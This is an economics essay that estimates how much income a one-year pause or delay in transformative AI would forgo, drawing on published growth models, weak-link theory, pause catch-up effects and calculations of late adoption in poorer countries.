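A stop of D years delays the economy's whole path by D years only if everything that drives growth also stops. If research effort depends only on how advanced the economy is, an economy that stops for a year then follows the same path it would have followed, one year later.

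Davidson uses this assumption to value research in 1800. If the world had 100 researchers that year, one more would have let them make 1.01 years' worth of progress in one year. Better technology then supported more people and a larger share of researchers, so every later milestone would have come a hundredth of a year sooner. In effect, the extra researcher would have replaced a hundredth of a year at the average income of 1800, about $700, with a hundredth of a year at today's $9,600.

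A complete one-year stop replaces a year at the income people would have reached by the end of the period with an extra year at today's income. The richer they would have become, the more they lose.

For research today, Davidson instead assumes that the population and the share of people in research grow each year regardless of what anyone has discovered. The world can then make up for a lost year of research in less than a year, because more researchers are at work by then. In Davidson's example, extra research moves technology forward by half a year. If the world does twice as much research per year by the time a later breakthrough is due, that breakthrough comes only a quarter of a year sooner.

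The same reasoning applies to a pause in research. If all research stopped for a year now, and the world was doing twice as much research per year by the time AI was due, AI would arrive about six months late. The forgone acceleration would be 8 log points instead of 16.

Computing power could have a similar effect on a pause in AI development. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models how fast an AI laboratory should advance. In the model, the stock of computing power keeps growing while the laboratory waits, so after the pause it passes later milestones faster than it would have at full speed without one. The model measures the effect in exposure to risk, which builds up with the time spent at each level of capability. A 12-month pause at the start of its scenario adds 0.028 units of exposure during the wait and saves 0.201 units afterwards, even if the laboratory learns nothing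 from the pause. The saving comes from faster progress after the pause, so the catch-up in that scenario is substantial.

For the income calculation, D should therefore be the number of years by which AI is delayed, which can be less than the length of the pause. If a laboratory paused for 12 months and then made up four of them, D would be two thirds of a year and the forgone acceleration would fall from 16 to 10.7 log points. If the pause also stopped companies from making or buying chips, there would be fewer chips to catch up with.

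### What if the delay changes ordinary growth?

So far, growth during the delay has been either g0 or zero. Real pauses could leave it somewhere in between, or even above g0. If g_d is the growth rate during the delay, the eventual loss is

(g1 − g_d) × D = (g0 − g_d) × D + (g1 − g0) × D

With g_d at zero this is the complete stop, and with g_d equal to g0 it is the AI-only delay.

Scientists already use AI tools, so a pause that took the tools away would also slow ordinary science. If growth fell from 2 to 1.7 percent, a one-year delay would cost 16.3 log points instead of 16. The extra 0.3 points belong to the standard loss because g0 already includes AI's present contribution, so it would be a mistake to count them again as forgone acceleration. A pause that only froze the tools at their current level would avoid this loss but end any gains from better versions.

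This addition to the loss is limited, because the standard loss cannot exceed g0 × D, or 2 log points for a one-year pause, unless income falls during the pause.

The limit matters for Barnett's argument in *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* that once AI drives nearly all growth, stopping AI amounts to stopping technology. If that is completely right, and human researchers have moved to other work by then and cannot quickly return, a pause could push g_d down to zero. With a g1 of 18 percent, this would raise the cost of a one-year delay from 16 to 18 log points, or by an eighth. With a g1 of 5 percent, the cost would rise from 3 to 5 log points, or by two thirds. Barnett's argument therefore makes the largest proportional difference to the estimate if AI's effect on growth is modest, although Barnett expects a large one.

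Even late in the transition, a pause in AI development might not stop growth. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) expect the accumulation of computers and robots to be the main source of growth once machines can do all essential work. In the model behind the 18 percent, growth also continues because people reinvest part of what the machines produce in more machines. In such an economy, most growth would survive a ban on training better AI but not a ban on building more computers. Barnett's conclusion fits best if growth still depends on new discoveries and the pause stops AI from making them.

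Early in the transition, growth during a pause might exceed g0. A commenter on Barnett's essay predicted that if basic AI intelligence stopped improving at its 2027 level, growth would still rise comfortably above 5 percent a year as companies adapted existing AI to robotics and other uses. The commenter expected robots to replace at least 10 percent of manual labour by 2030 even with a pause. Barnett was confident that robots would not replace that much by then, with or without a pause.

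This disagreement matters because the cost depends heavily on how much faster growth would be after the pause than during it. If growth were 5 percent during the pause and 18 percent afterwards, a one-year delay would cost 13 log points. If better AI could also raise growth only to 5 percent, the pause would cost nothing. In the formula, the standard loss becomes negative because existing AI makes up for part of the missing acceleration.

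Barnett also said that people mean different things by an "AI pause". As Barnett understands it, most advocates want to limit the supply of the specialised chips that AI companies use. Robot makers also need these chips, both for training and for simulations that generate training data. A limit would therefore slow robotics, though less than language models, because robotics depends more on collecting data. A ban on large training runs that did not limit the chip supply would allow more growth during the pause.

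### Published models contain one part or neither

No published model appears to report both the ordinary growth and the faster growth lost to a delay. Clancy, like Jones and Summers, estimates the loss from a year without research but not the loss from reaching faster growth later. Latham-Proença's calculator for late adopters estimates only the second loss.

Davidson comes closest, with an estimate for research in an ordinary future and a rougher one for research that brings forward a growth-boosting technology. In the rough version, R&D does 22 times as much good over 100 years as spending the money on the average person's consumption. This rises to 50 times if research is about to reach a level of technology at which a constant number of researchers can sustain 1 percent growth forever. But these estimates describe two different futures rather than two parts of one loss, and growth in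 the second case holds steady instead of accelerating.

Models that weigh the benefits of AI against its dangers tend to focus on whether to build it at all, rather than on the cost of delay. Growiec and Prettner compare a world that develops transformative AI with one that does not, and ask how much risk of human extinction people should accept in exchange for faster growth. They expect output growth to approach the 20 to 30 percent a year at which computing power has historically grown. If income per person grew that fast, a one-year delay would cost 18 to 28 log points in forgone acceleration.

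*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models how long a developer should hold back an open-weight AI system, one that anybody can download and run, and subtracts a fixed cost for each year of delay. That cost is an input to the model, so the model cannot show how the cost depends on growth. A fixed yearly cost is also hard to reconcile with a gradual transition, in which the income gap from a one-year delay starts near zero and takes 16 years to reach its full size.

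There seems to be no estimate, even a rough one, of how much benefit a pause on frontier training would forgo per unit of time. In *How much benefit does a pause pace cost us*, Guthmann reports not having seen a great analysis of this question. Answering it would require estimates of both g_d and g1.

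## How much could AI raise growth by speeding up science?

The loss from forgone acceleration, (g1 − g0) × D, depends on g1, the economy's growth rate with transformative AI. Published values of g1 range from barely above 2 percent a year to 30 percent or more. Most of the researchers behind these estimates expect AI itself to keep improving quickly. They disagree about how much an economy can speed up when AI does some of the work very well and people still have to do the rest.

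### From computing power to discoveries

AI takes over some research tasks, such as writing code, reading earlier papers or analysing data. The amount of research done, R in the ideas production function, then depends on computing power as well as the number of scientists.

In *AI and Our Economic Future* (*Journal of Economic Perspectives*, summer 2026), Jones thinks it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will speed up growth. One reason is the rapid growth in computing. Jones cites estimates that the effective computing power used to train AI models grows about tenfold a year, with roughly a fourfold gain from more and better chips multiplied by a 2.5-fold gain from better algorithms.

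Suppose computers could replace scientists in every research task, so that research effort also grew tenfold a year. In the long run, knowledge grows about one third as fast as research effort (the ratio is λ/(1 − φ)). A tenfold rise is 230 log points, so knowledge would grow by 77 log points a year, which is more than doubling. Science as a whole has not sped up like that because computers have so far replaced scientists in only some tasks.

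A one-time gain in research effort does much less. Suppose income grows by 1 percent a year because research effort rises steadily, and AI then permanently doubles that effort. With a λ of 1 and a φ of −2, growth jumps to 2 percent, then gradually returns to 1 percent as the easier discoveries run out. Income ends up 26 percent higher than it would have been. Holding growth at 18 percent through science alone would require research effort to rise by 54 log points, or 72 percent, every year.

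### When growth keeps accelerating

Machines can also produce goods, and extra output then raises later output in two ways. One percent more output pays for one percent more machines, which raises output by α percent, where α measures how much production relies on machines rather than people. It also pays for one percent more research, which eventually raises knowledge, and with it output, by λ/(1 − φ) percent. Growth accelerates without limit if

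α + λ/(1 − φ) > 1

because each gain in output then leads to a larger one. If α is zero, this is the earlier condition for automated research alone, that λ exceed 1 − φ.

In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argue that standard growth models consistently lead to explosive growth, about ten times today's rate or 30 percent a year, once AI can do most or all of the tasks that workers do. They take 0.32 as the value of λ/(1 − φ), so α has to exceed 0.68 to bring the sum of the two above 1, the threshold for explosive growth. A common measure of α is the share of income that goes to the owners of machines and buildings, which Jones and Tonetti put at 42 percent for American business in 2023 in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). The sum today is therefore about 0.74, well below the threshold.

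The share of production that machines must take over depends on phi. If λ is 1, a phi of −2 requires an α of 0.67, while a phi of −5 requires 0.83. If machines do all production, α is 1 and the sum exceeds 1 whatever phi is. A very negative phi then slows the acceleration but can't prevent it. Jones and Tonetti credit Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) with the general result that explosive growth is possible if AI fully automates both production and research. Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically even without automated research.

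Phi also differs between fields, and the fields that AI automates first may have the most favourable values. Jones's figure of 0.8 for computer chips implies a ratio of 5 if λ is 1, so chip research could pass the threshold on its own if better chips led to proportionally more computing for chip research. Davidson and colleagues simulate a similar feedback loop, in which full automation of software research, with only 5 percent automation in other sectors, produces a singularity within six years. A singularity here is a date at which the equations give infinite output. No real economy could produce infinite output, so the result is better read as a sign of very rapid growth until some limit outside the equations takes effect.

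Critics doubt that the numbers in the condition would stay constant. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) calls such forecasts a trivial consequence of "knife-edge" assumptions. Growth continues forever if output rises exactly in proportion to machines, but it eventually fades if output rises slightly less than proportionally. This objection is strong against a model with machines and no research, but weaker against the combined condition, which holds for any α between 0.68 and 1.

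The same essay makes a better point about the 0.32. Economists estimated it from a world in which people did the research, and adding large numbers of AI researchers might push it towards zero. Increasing returns in one industry also don't necessarily produce increasing returns for the whole economy. A pizzeria can reinvest its profits in making pizza more cheaply, but better ways of making pizza don't help anyone make the other things customers eventually want, such as hamburgers.

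### Weak links

A weak link is a part that limits the whole however good the other parts are. Jones's example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 because a rubber seal had gone brittle in the cold. A desktop computer today has about 100 million times the computing power of a top machine from the 1970s, but an economist who uses one isn't 100 million times more productive. Although the computer inverts a matrix almost instantly, somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert.

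Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential. Jones and Tonetti ask what happens if machines perform some tasks with infinite productivity while nothing else changes. If those tasks account for a share s of the economy's spending, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

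The table applies the formula to three cases. Software accounts for about 2 percent of American GDP, and work that people could do remotely on a computer accounts for perhaps a third. In the last row, machines do 95 percent of all tasks.

| Tasks done without limit | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2%) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| Cognitive work (one third) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
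| All but 5% of tasks | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3. At that value, infinitely productive cognitive work makes the economy only 19 percent richer. Spread over ten years, this one-time gain would add about 1.7 percentage points a year to growth during that decade and nothing afterward.

The formula also applies inside a laboratory. If AI did half of all research, measured by cost, at unlimited speed, a σ of 0.5 would double research effort, as in the earlier example. A σ of 0.3 would raise it by only 35 percent. Either way, growth would rise for a time and then fall back. For lasting acceleration, AI has to keep taking over more of the remaining tasks.

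### How slowly weak links might give way

Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines in American business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers at the tasks each performs. Growth has come mainly from shifting tasks from workers to machines. If firms had automated nothing further after 1950, at least 87 percent of productivity growth since then would not have happened, even though the machines already in use would have kept improving.

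In the model, ideas then improve the machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. This loop makes growth accelerate, but at two very different speeds.

If machines keep improving as they have across private business, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13 percent above its old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. In this second case, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Its simulation starts in 2020 with growth already at 4.2 percent, about twice the actual US rate, so its dates are too early. Growth approaches 10 percent about 20 years after the simulation starts.

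Whether growth in this model eventually explodes depends on one number, which Jones and Tonetti write as a capital phi:

Φ = λ/(1 − φ) × (θ_L + θ_K × s_K/(1 − s_K))

Here θ_K and θ_L are the percentages by which machines and workers improve when the stock of ideas grows by 1 percent, and s_K is the share of income that goes to capital. The term s_K/(1 − s_K) reflects that extra output is used to build more machines. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. If Φ is below 1, income per person eventually grows at Φ/(1 − Φ) times the growth rate of the population.

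Φ is 0.95 for private business and 2.06 for computers. With a population growing by 1 percent a year, a Φ of 0.95 implies a long-run growth rate of 19 percent, ten times today's rate, even in the case that looked like business as usual. The 19 percent figure also depends on φ, which is uncertain. Changing φ from −2 to −2.5, with everything else the same, would cut the long-run rate to about 4.4 percent, and changing it to −1.8 would make growth explosive.

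The cost of a delay in the next few decades depends much more on how quickly growth rises than on the rate it eventually reaches. In the private business case, growth takes centuries to get near 19 percent. Jones and Tonetti also vary the share of tasks that machines can never do. If that share is 3 percent, growth eventually falls back towards half a percent a year, the rate at which people improve. If machines take over every task, growth explodes. For the next 75 years, growth in these two versions is too similar to tell apart.

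Weak links slow growth even in the fast case. The full simulation takes about 40 years to reach infinite income, while a simple equation with the same Φ and starting growth rate takes 23.

These dates depend on historical estimates for which the two economists asked ChatGPT to list essential tasks and judge how many of them machines performed in each period. They call this measurement "heroic". If automation actually advanced at half the measured rate, the minimum by which machines improved faster than workers in private business would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

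The value of σ is just as important. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 and note that published estimates range from below 1 to above 1. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes simulations with a default equivalent to a σ of about 0.61. In these simulations, growth passes 30 percent once machines do roughly 50 to 70 percent of tasks. With a σ of 0.61, the formula for unlimited cognitive work gives a gain of 87 percent instead of 19 percent.

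Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) also traces most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. But people also disagree about how fast automation will happen. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040 because it expects automation to happen earlier than Jones is willing to assume. A model fitted to the past 70 years can't settle that dispute, because it shows what follows if AI automates work at a pace at least one industry has already reached, and the optimists expect a faster pace.

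### Where the published growth rates come from

The 18 percent used in the last section comes from the parameters that Korinek and Suh chose for an economy in which machines do all work. Science plays almost no part in it. In their main model, the complexity of the tasks that machines can handle rises at a fixed exponential rate, as computing power has. Once it passes the most complex task that a human can do, people are no longer scarce in any useful sense, and output rises in proportion to the number of machines. Growth then equals

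(share of output invested) × (output per unit of capital) − depreciation

Jones and Tonetti use typical values for today's economy in their model. People invest 20 percent of output, the capital stock is worth 2.5 years of output, and 5 percent of it wears out each year, which gives growth of 3 percent. To reach 18 percent, people would have to invest 57.5 percent of output, or each unit of capital would have to produce nearly three times as much as now. Either would be a large change, though machines that replace workers completely could plausibly bring about the second, since a factory could then run without waiting for staff.

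Korinek and Suh consider full automation within 20 years and, in an aggressive scenario, within five. Growth in these simulations is up to ten times as fast as in their business-as-usual case. Growth can become explosive when they add automated innovation, but adding a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, can hold growth back until output stagnates. The 18 percent is therefore the growth rate of an economy that has finished automating, keeps investing heavily and has not run out of any resource, rather than a forecast or an upper limit.

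Korinek and colleagues built a different model for Anthropic. In its extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. GDP is then also growing by 15 percent a year, and is 32 percent higher than it would have been without AI. GDP is 8.3 percent higher in the substantial scenario and 1.6 percent higher in the modest one. They don't assign probabilities to the scenarios.

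Faster science adds surprisingly little to growth, even in the extreme scenario. Through new ideas alone, AI raises labour productivity by well under 1 percent by 2030, because research still has to wait for physical tasks and a larger research effort takes years to build up knowledge. Korinek and colleagues call this a likely lower bound, since they leave out some of the feedback between research and automation. But if they are roughly right, nearly all the growth that a delay would postpone before 2030 comes from AI doing ordinary work rather than making discoveries. They stop at 2030 largely because they also leave out advances in robotics, so they show growth reaching 15 percent in one year but don't show that it would last.

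Moll and Imas accept that an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, but they consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and keep their baseline of 4 to 5 percent. They argue that new capabilities affect GDP with long and variable lags, and that an enormous improvement in one input doesn't by itself speed up the forces that produce growth. They make no claim about growth in 2080 or 2100. They contrast their view with predictions from people in the AI industry, including 10 to 15 percent from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and 30 percent or more from Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*.

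Jones expects the future to lie somewhere between a large acceleration and business as usual. Growth could exceed 5 percent a year if AI eventually removes nearly all the weak links, but Jones argues that the large gains will be delayed because the vast majority of those links must be removed first. The journal's managing editor, writing in Conversable Economist (*Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026), reads the article as predicting only a modest addition to growth in the medium term. Anthropic approached Jones about a job after the article was finished, and Jones has been a paid employee there since 30 June 2026, on leave from Stanford. An interest in AI's success would more naturally lead to high estimates than to cautious ones. That interest is a better reason to be careful with the later scenarios, which Jones helped write and Anthropic's own institute published.

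The lowest estimates cover the next decade and assume that AI mostly helps with existing tasks. Daron Acemoglu expects it to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel expect 0.7. According to MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, the two estimates use the same formula and differ only in their inputs. Neither is an estimate for transformative AI as defined here, but they show what a delay would cost if AI never became transformative.

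The next table uses these figures to estimate the growth acceleration lost to a one-year AI delay. The calculation assumes baseline growth of 2 percent and treats percentages as log points.

| Source | Growth with AI | Main assumption | Forgone acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu; Aghion and Bunel | 2.1% or less; 2.7% | AI helps with a limited set of tasks over a decade | Up to 0.1; 0.7 |
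| Jones and Tonetti, private business | 2.5% by 2075 | Automation continues at its historical pace | 0.5 |
| Moll and Imas | 4–5% | Large capability gains, long lags, next 10–15 years | 2–3 |
| Jones and Tonetti, computers | Nearly 10% after 20 years | All machines improve as fast as computers | Nearly 8 |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 15% in 2030 | AI does almost half of today's cognitive work | 13 |
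| Korinek and Suh | 18% | Machines do all work | 16 |
| Bayesian Investor | At least 30% by 2040 | Automation comes much earlier than in the weak-link model | At least 28 |

Some of these rates are for GDP, which also grows with the population, so the gain per person is slightly smaller. This matters most in the row for Moll and Imas. The rates also apply to different years, which is a bigger problem. A one-year delay costs 16 log points only after growth has reached 18 percent, so someone who finds full automation plausible by 2060 but not by 2035 should use a much smaller number for 2035.

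*AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a bet on whether American output per person will rise by at least 15 percent in a single year before the end of 2033. The rise is measured from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession wouldn't be enough. The economist Arnold Kling reads the odds as four to one against, which would put the chance at about 20 percent. In the same roundup, the forecaster Gad Levanon expects growth of 3 to 4 percent a year through 2031 if there is no recession.

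### Has anything like this happened before?

Clancy, whose estimate of the cost of a science pause excludes AI-driven growth, distrusts growth models when they are applied to explosive growth. In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate with Besiroglu in Asterisk, Clancy argues that every model simplifies, and that a simplification that is harmless in ordinary times may matter a great deal outside them. The theory behind explosive growth is based on economies that grow by a few percent a year. Clancy also expressed some scepticism to 80,000 Hours that the arrival of very capable AI would transform the world at one distinct moment.

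Besiroglu answers that growth has accelerated before. The world economy grows much faster now than before the industrial revolution, and early farming societies probably grew faster than the hunter-gatherers who preceded them. On that view, it would be surprising if growth stayed at 2 percent forever. Besiroglu adds that countries catching up with richer ones have often grown at double-digit rates.

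The first reply depends on how one measures an acceleration. The industrial revolution multiplied the growth rate many times over but added only about two percentage points, while a move from 2 to 30 percent would add 28. The second reply supports some models better than others. Countries that grew by 10 percent a year mostly installed technology that already existed elsewhere. Their growth shows that a society can build factories, roads and power stations at that pace, which is what Korinek and Suh's 18 percent requires, but it doesn't show that anyone can discover new technology so quickly.

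### What the evidence from 2026 shows

Mathematics gives the clearest sign that AI can speed up discovery. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), a post by djbinder on the forum LessWrong, counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as solved within six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a full year was four, so the recent pace is about 16 times as fast.

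This is strong evidence against the idea that AI can only help with routine parts of research. But mathematics has fewer weak links than almost any other science. Nobody has to grow cells, recruit patients or wait for a regulator, and a computer can check many of the proofs. The problems on the list were also already famous, so people had long since decided they were worth solving. *Does AI speed up research?*, a 2026 post by Iyer and a co-author, argues that AI speeds up experiments, data analysis and writing, but that research taste, the skill of choosing what to work on, remains the bottleneck.

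Even an unlimited supply of mathematics would raise total research only slightly if other fields stayed the same. If mathematics made up 2 percent of research spending, total research would rise by 2 percent under the weak-link formula with a σ of 0.5. The formula omits the possibility that mathematical results make other research easier, which over decades could matter more than the direct gain.

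AI research is a more important test, because better AI can speed up further AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that AI now writes most of the code at the companies that build it and is on track to automate most AI research within a few years. According to the paper, preliminary evidence suggests that years of progress could then happen in months or less, though this is very uncertain.

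In October 2026 Google DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory, reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but the laboratory's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. However, in a November interview, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in recent gains (The News International, 29 November).

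Both statements could be true, even though they seem to conflict. When ideas get harder to find, steady progress takes an ever larger research effort. AI may be supplying much of the increase, so that progress would have slowed without it. In that case AI is a major factor in the gains even though the index shows no acceleration. Something may also have changed between the two statements. The October report deserves more weight for now because it includes measurements and the interview remark does not. Little can be inferred about g1 from either, since an index of AI capabilities can rise at any speed without a matching change in income.

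### Why faster discovery may leave growth at 2 percent

Electricity, antibiotics, the transistor and the internet all arrived during the 150 years in which American income grew by about 2 percent a year. Chips also became steadily denser for six decades, but growth didn't rise permanently.

Prices are part of the reason. When machines become very good at a task, its price falls and people spend a smaller share of their income on it, so each further improvement adds less to GDP. Televisions, for example, have become cheap, while health care and child care have become expensive. Growth then depends increasingly on the work that is hardest to improve. Another reason is that companies can take decades to reorganise around a new technology.

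Jones suggests another explanation for steady growth, which changes how to think about a delay. Growth should slow as the ideas within one technology run out, but each new general technology may have arrived in time to keep it at 2 percent. AI could be the next in the series, in which case it might raise income enormously compared with a world without it, even if growth stayed at 2 percent.

A delay would then still lower income, because the loss depends on the difference between growth with AI and growth without it. If growth would stay at 2 percent with AI but fade to 1 percent without it, each year of delay would lower income by 1 log point, even though growth would never accelerate. The same fade would add 1 log point to the loss from a one-year delay in every other scenario. With g1 at 5 percent, the loss would rise from 3 log points to 4.

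## What do published calculations give for a year of delay?

Published estimates of the cost of late or restricted AI range from about seven months of one economy's output to more than a quadrillion dollars, but they measure different things. One economist models poorer countries that adopt AI late, and another models a permanent limit on what AI may do. An investor has estimated how far share prices would fall if governments paused AI in 2028.

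### Ten years late in poorer countries

The most detailed calculation covers low- and middle-income countries other than China, which together have 5.4 billion people. Latham-Proença treats production as a long list of tasks, such as driving a truck, welding a joint or filing taxes. A person or a machine can do each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. If machines do a share f of the tasks, output is

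Y = (K/f)^f × (AL/(1 − f))^(1 − f)

where K is the stock of machines, L the number of workers and A their productivity. While f is below 1, each extra machine adds less than the one before because people still have to do the other tasks. When f reaches 1, the human part of the formula disappears and output rises in proportion to the number of machines.

Machines get cheaper every year, so firms automate harder and harder tasks. A few tasks are easy to automate, most are moderately hard and a few are very hard, so automation follows an S-shaped path over the 15-year takeoff. Machines take over 24 percent of today's human work by year 5, 76 percent by year 10 and all of it by year 15. Growth in the leading economies rises from 2 percent to 4.4 percent in year 5, 12.2 percent in year 10 and 18 percent in year 15.

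Latham-Proença sets growth at 2 percent today and 18 percent under full automation (Korinek and Suh's figure), then draws a smooth curve between the two instead of deriving the growth rates from the production formula. On this curve, automating the first half of human work adds 5.7 percentage points to growth and automating the second half adds 10.3.

Poorer economies follow the same path D years later. Low wages and expensive machines both postpone the date at which a machine becomes the cheaper choice, and the lag is

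D = h × log₂(r)

Here h is the number of years in which machine costs halve, and r is how many times as high the ratio of machine costs to labour costs is as in the leading economies. If costs halve every three years and the ratio is ten times as high, the lag is about ten years. Past lags were similar. The internet, personal computers and mobile phones reached slow-adopting countries six to eight years after fast-adopting ones, and Latham-Proença adds a few years because poorer countries also use new technology less intensively once they have it.

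The calculation then compares income in the poorer countries with and without the ten-year lag. Income starts at $4,200 a person and would grow by 2.5 percent a year without AI. The comparison covers 25 years, the 15-year takeoff plus the ten-year lag, and does not address whether the late adopters catch up afterwards.

By year 25, income is about $108,000 a person without the delay and $22,000 with it, a ratio of 4.95. Discounted at 4 percent a year, the lost income comes to $1.25 quadrillion, more than eleven times what the world now produces in a year. Nearly two thirds of the loss falls in the last five years, so the total depends heavily on the assumption that within 25 years, countries that are poor today could have a higher average income than the United States has now.

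### Why the tenth year costs less than the first

In its published calculation, Coefficient Giving values each year of faster adoption at about $42.6 trillion. This is the gain from shortening the delay from ten years to nine. Each further year gained is worth more than the last, so the average over all ten years is higher, at $125 trillion per year.

| Change in the delay | Extra income, discounted | Extra wellbeing |
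|---|---|---|
| From 10 years to 9 | $42.6 trillion | CG$381 trillion |
| Average of all ten years | $125 trillion | CG$614 trillion |
| From 1 year to none | $250 trillion | CG$840 trillion |

Latham-Proença published the first row and the ten-year totals. The last row uses the same formulas and assumes population growth of 1.2 percent a year, which reproduces the published results. The CG dollars in the last column are benchmarked, as in Clancy's estimates, to a dollar given to somebody who earns $50,000.

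Part of the difference comes from compounding. By year 25, adopting AI one year sooner raises income by 17 percent in either case. Income per person rises from about $22,000 to $25,500 in a country that would otherwise be ten years late, and from $92,000 to $108,000 in a country that would be one year late.

Timing also matters. Shortening a ten-year delay to nine changes nothing for the first nine years, because AI hasn't arrived in either case. Removing a one-year delay raises income from the start, so the gain adds up for longer before the window ends. Compounding doesn't affect the wellbeing column, which gives equal percentage changes in income equal weight, but timing alone means the first year of delay reduces wellbeing more than twice as much as the tenth.

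The $42.6 trillion figure is therefore a reasonable value for slightly shortening a long lag, but it is much too low for the first year of delay.

### How the result changes with automation

The central case assumes that machines eventually do everything people do now, including physical work. The loss from delay falls quickly if automation is less complete.

| Share of human work automated | Final growth rate | Income ratio after 25 years | Loss of wellbeing | Eventual gap from a one-year delay |
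|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18% | 4.95 | CG$6.14 quadrillion | 16 log points |
| 75% | 12.1% | 2.7 | CG$3.96 quadrillion | 10 log points |
| 50% | 7.7% | 1.8 | CG$2.28 quadrillion | 6 log points |

The speed of the takeoff matters about as much. The loss of wellbeing within the window is CG$2.43 quadrillion if the takeoff lasts 30 years instead of 15, and CG$9 quadrillion if it lasts five. With 10 percent growth instead of 18 percent, the loss falls to CG$3.17 quadrillion, and with 30 percent it rises to CG$10.42 quadrillion. Latham-Proença warns against varying these inputs too freely, since rapidly falling machine costs would shorten both the takeoff and the lag.

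Many economists expect AI to add only tenths of a percentage point to growth. If they are right, there would be no takeoff in growth to delay. Latham-Proença replies in the Coefficient Giving post that people who expected AI to become powerful have a better record over the past five years than those who doubted it. But that record is of predictions about what AI can do, and Moll and Imas doubt that growth will follow capabilities so quickly.

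Other sceptics think 18 percent growth is too high. AI experts in one forecasting exercise expected growth of roughly 5 percent in 2050 even if AI progressed rapidly. Latham-Proença replies that such forecasts don't assume full automation, and that readers who agree with them can lower the model's growth ceiling. That is fair, but in the model, final growth of 5 percent corresponds to automating only 30 percent of today's human work. A ten-year delay would then leave income 26 percent lower, compared with 80 percent lower in the central case.

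The most damaging objection is that AI might automate thinking but not physical work. Coefficient Giving concedes that its post's main point would then matter much less, partly because poorer countries with many young workers could specialise in physical work and sell the results abroad.

Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft, objected that a fixed lag may be too optimistic, because many countries never fully adopted earlier technologies such as electricity. Latham-Proença largely agrees. If poorer countries never complete the transition, they lose more than the model shows, but "delay" no longer describes their loss accurately.

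### What carries over to a worldwide delay

Science plays almost no part in this calculation, as in the Korinek and Suh model that produced the 18 percent figure. The faster growth comes from automation and from reinvesting output in more machines. The poorer countries lose ten years of building and using machines that others have already invented.

If AI came late everywhere, low wages, expensive loans and unreliable electricity would no longer explain the delay, because nobody would have the machines. But a country that receives the same boost a year late still ends up 16 log points poorer, whether it couldn't afford the machines or nobody had yet designed them.

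The dollar totals don't apply to a one-year worldwide delay, because poorer countries would already be ten years behind. The delay would make them eleven years late and cost them another $33 trillion within the same 25 years. The leading economies, which produce about $87 trillion of the world's $110 trillion, would go from no delay to one year. With 2 percent baseline growth, a constant population and the same takeoff, they would lose about $690 trillion.

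Together, these losses come to roughly $720 trillion for one year's delay, or six and a half years of today's world output. Nobody has published this figure, and it depends on every assumption of the central case and on where the window ends. By year 25 the yearly loss is growing by 18 percent a year while discounting reduces it by only 4 percent, so counting five more years would more than double the leading economies' loss.

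### AI agents compared with AI tools

RAND's much lower figure comes from a model in which science does affect growth. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) compares two permanent scenarios over 2025 to 2045. In one, AI is only a tool that makes workers and researchers more productive, so the size of the human population still limits growth. In the other, AI agents work and do research by themselves, and their number rises with the stock of computing hardware.

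Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs. The two that matter most are how much hardware one agent needs, which varies a thousandfold between runs, and the share of output the economy spends on hardware. Growth averages 2.0 percent a year with tools and 5.8 percent with agents. By 2045, the economy with agents is on average 3.6 times as large.

The median gap in growth is smaller, at 2.6 percentage points rather than 3.8. A steady gap of 2.6 points would make the economy with agents only about 1.7 times as large as the economy with tools after 20 years. In some runs the economy with agents becomes thousands of times larger, which pulls up the average. In 2 percent of runs the economy with tools grows faster, because agents are few and not much better than people.

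The biggest accelerations come from research. Sytsma finds that growth by 2045 is more than 25 percentage points faster with agents than with tools when agents make up at least 90 percent of researchers, but the difference is small when they make up less than a quarter. Agents have to become numerous enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. Most of the gain comes after 2040, so a comparison that stopped in 2035 would miss nearly all of it.

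The figure of 3.8 percentage points is for a permanent ban on agents, not a one-year delay. In the model, agents can start to multiply at some date between 2026 and 2030, and Sytsma also estimates the value of making that date one year earlier.

| Discount rate | Median value | Range from the 5th to the 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7 years of GDP | 0.3 to 5.9 |
| 8% | 0.6 years of GDP | 0.2 to 3.8 |
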